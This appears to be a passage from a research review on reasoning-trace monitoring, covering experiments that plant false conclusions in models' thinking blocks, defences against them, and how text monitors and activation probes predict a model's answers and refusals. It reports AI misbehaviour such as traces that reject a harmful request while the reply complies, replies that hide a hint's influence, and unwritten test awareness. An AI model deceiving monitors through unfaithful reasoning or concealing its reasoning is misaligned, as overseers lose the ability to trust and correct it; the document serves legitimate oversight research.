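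Of 24,451 traces, 2,914 explicitly settled on the false answer before the thinking block closed, but 742 of these (25%) still led to a correct reply. In a published example, the model looked at the image again during the answer stage and corrected itself. The reverse, a correct conclusion in the thinking block followed by the false answer in the reply, happened only 22 times.

When a trace explicitly ended on the false answer, the reply usually didn't correct it. When the reply's answer did differ from the trace's, it was nearly always an improvement, as one might expect on questions the models could answer unaided. Most of these cases came from two models, MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B.

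However, a planted premise can determine the reply even if the trace never states the false answer as a conclusion. The adoption rates imply roughly 6,000 false replies, but at most 2,172 of them can have followed thinking blocks that settled on the false answer. In most of the other cases, the thinking block apparently never stated an explicit answer.

### Why some planted text succeeds

These experiments differ in several ways at once. The table adds the stored traces of Li and colleagues and an experiment from *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues gave distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters a complete but wrong solution, written by a weaker model, and left the thinking block open.

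| Study | Planted text | Position | Could the model keep reasoning? | What could expose the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Altered digits in a result | End of an old trace, in the prompt | Yes | Redoing the calculation | Three of five models averaged 1.00 on word problems |
| Hao and colleagues | Instruction to omit an item | Start of the thinking block | Yes | Nothing, as there was no single right answer | 56–93% of lists omitted the item |
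| von Recum and colleagues | One wrong step | Five points in the model's own trace | Yes | The problem and the earlier steps | Most models nearly always recovered |
| Yang and colleagues | Complete wrong solution | Start of the thinking block | Yes | Solving the problem again | Accuracy fell sharply |
| Lyu and colleagues | False detail of an image | Start of the thinking block | Yes | The image | 50–78% recovered |
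| Li and colleagues | Outdated conclusion | Whole thinking block, then closed | No | Documents in the input | 66–87% repeated it |

Qwen3-14B rarely repeated an outdated conclusion once it could reason again, so the chance to keep reasoning matters. It isn't enough on its own, though, because models had that chance in five of the six experiments.

The position of the planted error doesn't explain the differences either. In von Recum and colleagues' study, early edits did more harm, but most models still recovered from a wrong step inserted just 10% of the way through. Lyu and colleagues found much lower recovery from a false sentence at the start.

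The strongest evidence on checking comes from comparisons within one study. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the image with text but kept the same false sentence in the same position, recovery on natural scenes rose from 50% to 86%. Models are therefore much more likely to reject a claim when they can easily use the evidence against it.

Plausibility matters for a similar reason. A wrong wall colour is as believable as the right one, while a wrong number on a chart can clash with the other figures. Small changes to a calculation were also harder to catch than large ones. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, though, DeepSeek-R1 omitted the item more often when the reason given in the instruction was extreme than when it was plausible, perhaps because the extreme instructions were also more emphatic.

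How well the model can solve the problem also matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* made the same kind of numerical change to one step of Gemma-2-9B's working on two sets of arithmetic problems. The change led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school problems and 64.5% of the time on a harder multi-step set. On an easy problem, the model can find the answer without the altered step. This may largely explain why recovery was so high for von Recum and colleagues, who used only problems that every model had solved.

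### Defences

A model might be able to resist a planted conclusion by noticing that its trace has been altered. Napa and colleagues tested whether four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, could detect such changes. They altered half of the traces and told the models that changes were possible. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which traces had been altered, even when the second half of a trace was missing. They did no better on their own traces than on other models' traces. Without the warning, they performed at chance.

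A model can also reject planted text without recognising it as foreign, or recognise it and follow it anyway. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted reasoning that argued against a model's stable preferences on harmless choices, such as between two kinds of video game. They couldn't edit Claude Opus 4.5's real thinking block, so they placed a similar passage in its visible reply. The model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. In about 25% of cases it returned to that preference but didn't identify the text as foreign when asked, and in about 11% it identified the text as foreign but still followed it.

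Prompts that ask for a check have had mixed results. Cui and colleagues tried three on the word problems:

| Model | No warning | "May contain errors" | "Contains errors, ignore it" | Same, with a set opening for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
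| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The headings paraphrase the prompts, and the scores are average compromising rates, where 0.50 means complete resistance. The set opening, which made the model start its reply by reconsidering, worked best, but in the longer arithmetic tests it sometimes led DeepSeek-R1 to make new calculation errors. The warnings appeared to make o3-mini worse, though with six problems this could be chance.

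A cue inside the thinking block can help when the model has evidence it can use. When Lyu and colleagues added a sentence about checking the claim against the image, recovery on natural scenes rose by 2 to 15 percentage points for all ten models. But the cue also made models doubt true statements. On chart questions, Qwen3.6-35B's recovery fell by 14.5 points, and it kept only 79.6% of the answers it had got right when given a true statement. Increasing the models' attention to the image had little effect.

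Von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after each edit. For edits made 10% of the way through the logic traces, this raised recovery from unrelated reasoning by 20.5 points. It raised recovery from a wrong step by only 0.9 points, but that rate had little room to improve. Yang and colleagues found that a similar cue helped considerably after a complete wrong solution, but accuracy remained far below what the models achieved when they solved the problem from scratch.

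Developers can also keep the thinking block free of text the model didn't write, which helped with Li and colleagues' outdated traces. When the text was a false statement about a natural scene, moving it to the user's message raised Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84% to 37%. A model that checks its own reasoning may still defer to a user, as the experiments on user pressure also suggest.

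When agents share traces, recovery depends more on which model continues the trace than on which model began it. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time when it continued an edited trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. The small model recovered only 67.1% of the time when it continued an edited trace from QwQ-32B.

Training on recovery produced the largest gains in the image tests. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces in which a false statement is checked against the image and corrected. On new questions, recovery rose from 61.1% to 88.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% for MiMo-VL-7B. Control models trained on traces with true statements reached 69.6% and 58.8%, respectively. The improvement carried over to a wording not used in training, and accuracy after true statements stayed above 93%. All the false statements came at the start of the block, so the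 test doesn't show whether the training would help with a false conclusion at the end.

Reinforcement learning can teach recovery in a similar way. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a method that starts some training traces with deliberately flawed reasoning about safety and rewards the model for overriding it. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) instead used the openings of a small model's own rare failures on math problems it usually solved. Training from these openings raised its average accuracy on five math tests from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems reached 40.7%. The model recovered better from misleading openings but also became somewhat more likely to depart from correct ones.

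## How well can a monitor predict the answer from a trace with conflicting conclusions?

A reasoning trace can contain more than one conclusion because of planted text, pressure from a user or ordinary revision during reasoning. A monitor has to predict which conclusion the model will act on, using either the whole trace or, if it is meant to intervene before the reply, only the part written so far.

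Predicting the reply is a different task from finding the right answer. A monitor that can solve the remainder problem can identify 7 as correct, but it still has to predict whether the model will reply with 7 or 27.

### Selection rules as reading rules

A monitor could predict the answer with any of the four selection rules, but each would fail on some traces. When the trace is complete, the obvious choice is the last candidate, though the accuracy of this rule depends heavily on the model. On Garcia's problems with a wrong closing answer, this rule would have correctly predicted most of Qwen3-8B's replies but almost none of Qwen2.5-32B's.

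The first-candidate rule does well on easy problems because most first answers there are also the final answers. It fails on traces where the model switches to a different answer. Picking the most frequent candidate is slow to reflect a switch. After 11, 12, 12 and 7, this rule still picks 12, even if the model's forced answer has already changed to 7.

To apply the best-checked rule, the monitor has to judge whether each check was sound. On a hard problem, this may take as much skill as solving it. Even a monitor that judged every check correctly would predict some answers wrongly, because models sometimes abandon answers they have confirmed. Every rule can also fail on a partial trace, because the model may not yet have written the conclusion it will use.

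Asking the model afterwards is no substitute, since models seldom named a planted instruction as the cause of their answer.

### What activations show before the text does

Boppana and colleagues compared their probe and forced answers with a text-reading monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on partial traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of scientific reasoning.

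A linear probe, which reads the activations at a single token, predicted R1's final answer on MMLU with 31.9% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. An attention probe, which learns which of the tokens so far to weight most heavily and combines their activations, reached 88.0%. Information about the coming answer therefore seems to be concentrated at particular tokens, and a monitor that reads the activations at an arbitrary point could miss it.

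On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text monitor could predict an answer. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

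To measure this difference, Boppana and colleagues divided each trace into slices of 5% and compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose:

performativity = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |, averaged over the slices

They smoothed the accuracy curves before taking the slopes. In an invented example, accuracy rises in a straight line over a trace of length 1. The probe goes from 85% to 95% and the monitor from 35% to 90%, so the slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, and the measure is their difference, 0.45. Here the probe can usually predict the answer from the activations at the start, while the monitor needs to read more of the text.

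| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the difference nearly disappears for R1 but falls by only about half for gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss probe was weak on GPQA, averaging 50.7% accuracy, because the researchers had trained it only on MMLU. But forced answers, which need no trained probe, show a similar pattern.

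The figure of 0.012 shows only that the monitor and the probe improved at about the same rate. The monitor could still predict less well than the probe. If the probe rose from 30% to 80% and the monitor from 20% to 70%, the slopes would match and the measure would be 0, but the monitor would be 10 points behind throughout.

The monitor's instructions also account for part of the difference on MMLU. It was instructed not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" unless the text favoured an option. A monitor allowed to solve easy questions could often have guessed R1's answer before reading any of the trace. The comparison therefore measures only how well a monitor can predict the answer from the written reasoning.

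### Does backtracking show that the answer is still open?

The word "wait" would be useless to a monitor if a model wrote it just as often when its answer was already settled. Boppana and colleagues tested this by picking out the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. They then used Gemini to mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation.

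Such steps made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that the answer is still open. But a roughly twofold difference doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that backtracking occurs "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts.

A "wait" in the trace is a poor guide to when the answer changes. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large probe shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA. With gpt-oss-120b, the written change tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with the window size and with how large a shift had to be to count. A monitor can use a "wait" to mark a whole trace as uncertain, but not to predict whether the model will use the conclusion before it or the one after it.

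A probe can also give high confidence to an answer that the model later abandons. In one R1 trace about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's confidence in option B rose to about 90% after the model had considered each option under Python 2 rules. At step 38, the trace noted that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A monitor that stopped at step 37 would have made a confident but wrong prediction, whether it used the text or the probe.

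The R1 probe's confidence was generally a good guide to its accuracy. The gpt-oss probe was overconfident on GPQA, so a confidence threshold chosen on one kind of question may not be reliable on another.

### Steps written after the model has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, gave two yes-or-no labels to each step in traces from nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems.

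The internal label comes from the logit lens, a method that converts a layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the model's last. This label is "yes" if the correct answer's token has a probability above 0.3. The text label is "yes" once the correct answer has appeared in the trace. On average, the two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps.

The researchers sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types, with 168,302 detections in all:

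| Type | What the detector looks for | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The labels disagree and the answer's probability moves by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps with no change in the stated answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | The labels disagree and internal confidence is high | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | The labels disagree for a while, then agree again with no written revision | 5.2% |
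| Premature convergence | The internal label turns to "yes" at least two steps before the text label | 1.4% |

Li, Yang and colleagues interpret the 58.0% of detected mismatches as text written after the model has settled on its answer. In a closer analysis of 314 traces that contained confabulated steps, these made up 30.9% of the steps.

Some of the 58.0% may not follow a settled answer. The detector also triggers when the text already contains the correct answer but the internal probability is low and stays low. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces with no premature convergence, so there could be many such cases. In the 314 traces, however, the answer's average probability during these steps was 0.85, so the model seemed to have settled on an answer there. The committed answer never changed during a confabulated step in those traces, but the definition of such a step nearly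 guarantees this because it requires the probability to barely change.

To test whether confabulated steps affect the answer, the researchers replaced one such step with text of the same length from another trace, then had the model answer. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and a random step by 2.1. Confabulated steps mattered least, although no single step mattered much on average. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

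They also cut traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer at once. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same trace at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than when they cut it a step or two away. But they had chosen the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, which biases the comparison in favour of that step. Cutting there was also no more accurate than cutting nearby on MATH-500 and GPQA, where the model may still have been computing its answer.

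Some of the text that looks like deliberation therefore does not affect the final answer, and a conclusion that first appears there could mislead a monitor.

Both labels track only the correct answer, so the method can't follow how a trace moves between conflicting conclusions, such as 7 and 27 in the remainder example. There, the text label would turn to "yes" when the trace first stated 7 and stay "yes" after the trace moved on to 27. It would turn to "yes" even if the trace mentioned 7 only to reject it.

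The contradictory states are closer to such a contest. In one trace from Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA, the logit lens gave option B a probability of 0.72 while the text supported C. Contradictory states made up 7.1% of detections for Qwen2.5-32B and 28.9% for a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the confabulated share fell from 57.6% to 37.4%. A monitor tuned to one model's mismatches could therefore be tuned to the wrong kind for its successor.

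### Why conflicting traces need their own score

A monitor's average accuracy over all traces can make it look much better at resolving conflicts than it is. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 traces, 100 contain conflicting conclusions. If the monitor predicts the reply correctly for 99% of the traces without a conflict and 60% of those with one, its overall accuracy is 95.1%.

| Traces | Number | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
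|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Conflicting conclusions | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The monitor predicts the final answer correctly for 95.1% of all traces, but for only 60% of those with conflicting conclusions, which account for 40 of its 49 errors. If each conflicting trace has two candidate answers, random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

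The average can also rank monitors in the wrong order. Suppose a second monitor scores 98% on the traces without conflict and 68% on those with it. Its overall accuracy is 95.0%, slightly lower than the first monitor's, although it is clearly better on the difficult traces. The average also depends on the mix of traces. If half of them contained conflicts, the first monitor's accuracy would fall to 79.5% with no change in its ability.

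An evaluation must therefore score conflicting traces separately and include enough of them. With only 100, a measured accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which barely distinguishes the monitor from a coin toss. Reporting the last-candidate rule's accuracy on the same traces would also help, because it would show whether the monitor predicts any better than that rule.

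Boppana and colleagues average over all their questions, so their curves don't show how well the probe or the text monitor did when a trace supported two options. Their split between the easier MMLU and the harder GPQA is at best a partial substitute, because a question's difficulty doesn't determine how many conclusions its trace contains.

### From quiz answers to decisions

Safety monitors mostly need to predict decisions, such as whether a model will refuse or comply with a harmful request. Unlike quiz answers, these outcomes don't have to appear in the trace as candidates. One paragraph may describe a request as illegal, and the next may set out steps for fulfilling it.

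In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied such traces. They gave five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters harmful requests from three standard test sets, and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. All five models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, without the extra safety training that commercial developers usually add. In one example, the trace concluded that the model should not respond to an illegal request, but the reply gave the instructions.

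The monitors that read text included general language models, a smaller classifier trained for the task, classifiers that detect harmful content, and seven graduate students. The alternative was a linear probe on the activations at the end of a sentence. Because up to 75% of replies were unsafe, a monitor that always predicted "unsafe" could be right 75% of the time without reading anything. Chan and colleagues therefore scored the monitors by how well they picked out the refusals:

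F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted refusals that were real, and recall is the share of real refusals that the monitor predicted. If there are 25 real refusals and a monitor predicts 30, 20 of them correctly, its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 score 73%. The monitor that always predicts "unsafe" has an F1 score of 0 because it never predicts a refusal. The table gives F1 scores for s1.1-7B, one of the five models, on complete traces of about 500 tokens.

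| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Trained text classifier (ModernBERT) | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmful-content classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also did best in a smaller comparison with GPT-4.1 and the students, where it was trained on 100 examples and all the monitors were tested on 60. Students who had studied the 100 examples did worse than those who had not. Interviews suggested that they had picked up irrelevant cues, such as trace length and transition words.

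The probe's advantage is less clear for other models. On StrongReject, it also had the best F1 score for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. But on a measure of how well each monitor ranked the replies across all possible cut-offs, a harmful-content classifier that read the trace paragraph by paragraph scored about the same as the probe for one of these models (53.2 against 52.7) and higher for the other (61.1 against 54.2).

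The probe's F1 score rose steadily with more of the trace, from about 50 with none of it to 75–80 with all of it. The initial score suggests that the probe partly detected which requests the model tends to refuse. The score then rose as the model reasoned, so the decision was not generally fixed in advance.

The trace strongly constrains the decision. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that fixing a particular trace greatly reduced the variation in whether each of four open models refused. In distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence could completely determine whether the model refused. The text may therefore still contain the information needed to predict the answer, even though text readers score poorly. A reader may see the arguments on both sides without knowing how much weight the model gives each one.

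This suggests that anyone who can run the model could monitor it simply by closing the finished trace, generating several replies, and examining them before releasing any. If the trace fixes the decision, the replies should nearly all agree. The method takes more compute than a probe, and it can't help if the dangerous act happens before the trace ends, as it might when an agent calls tools while it reasons.

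The main result from quiz questions seems to carry over to refusals, where activations also often predict the outcome earlier or better than the text does. However, a linear probe on a single token worked for refusal but nearly failed for option letters, perhaps because a general inclination to refuse persists through the trace while the letter of an answer does not. This explanation is only a guess, since the models and layers also differed.

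We don't know whether the result extends to agents that must act or hold back. No published study appears to have collected agent traces that argue for both options and scored predictions of what the agent then did. An agent may make such a decision over many steps, and it can carry out part of a plan. Chan and colleagues also didn't separately score the traces that argued both ways, though they report that such mixed signals were common.

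### When only a summary is visible

Some developers show users only a summary of the trace. A summary of the remainder example might read "tested several numbers against both conditions and settled on 27". It would leave out the successful check on 7, the repetition of 12 and the order of the candidates, so a monitor could not apply most of the reading rules. The monitor might also miss the conflict entirely. In the invented test above, some of the 100 difficult traces would then look like the 900 easy ones, and nobody could score them separately.

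There is little direct evidence on summaries. The closest comes from comparing traces with replies, which, like summaries, leave out much of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions containing misleading hints. It reports that in 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged a hint's influence, the reply did not mention it. The figure was above 90% for gpt-oss-120b and Step-3.5-Flash, although some of Step-3.5-Flash's outputs had been cut short. Only the reply acknowledged the hint in 0.5% of cases.

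A good summariser would probably do better than this, because a summary is meant to report the reasoning, while a reply only has to answer the user. The result still shows how much a monitor can miss when it sees only text written for someone else. Reading the full trace would not be enough either, because in 11.8% of cases the model acknowledged the hint's influence in neither the trace nor the reply.

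*Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests flagging any difference between the trace and the reply. This would catch many omissions, but it wouldn't show which of the two to trust. Replies rewritten to match the trace were less accurate than the originals.

### Monitoring activations in late 2026

Developers now have another reason to look beyond the text, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 are much better than their predecessors at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Such a model might weigh two conclusions internally and write down only one, so a text monitor would find no conflict. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers are more worried than before that reading a model's outputs and reasoning will catch fewer problems.

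At least one leading company already monitors activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A probe here doesn't have to decide a case alone, because later layers can examine what it flags.

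Anthropic has also developed a way to turn activations into readable text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A better reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but had not written that down, and the researchers confirmed these cases by other methods.

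The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description can still be wrong. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations.

All of these methods require a model's activations, so outsiders can't apply them to a closed model. Outsiders can test the methods on open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions. A researcher could run one on traces like the remainder example and check whether the descriptions at the end of the thinking block, before the model replies, point to 7 or 27.
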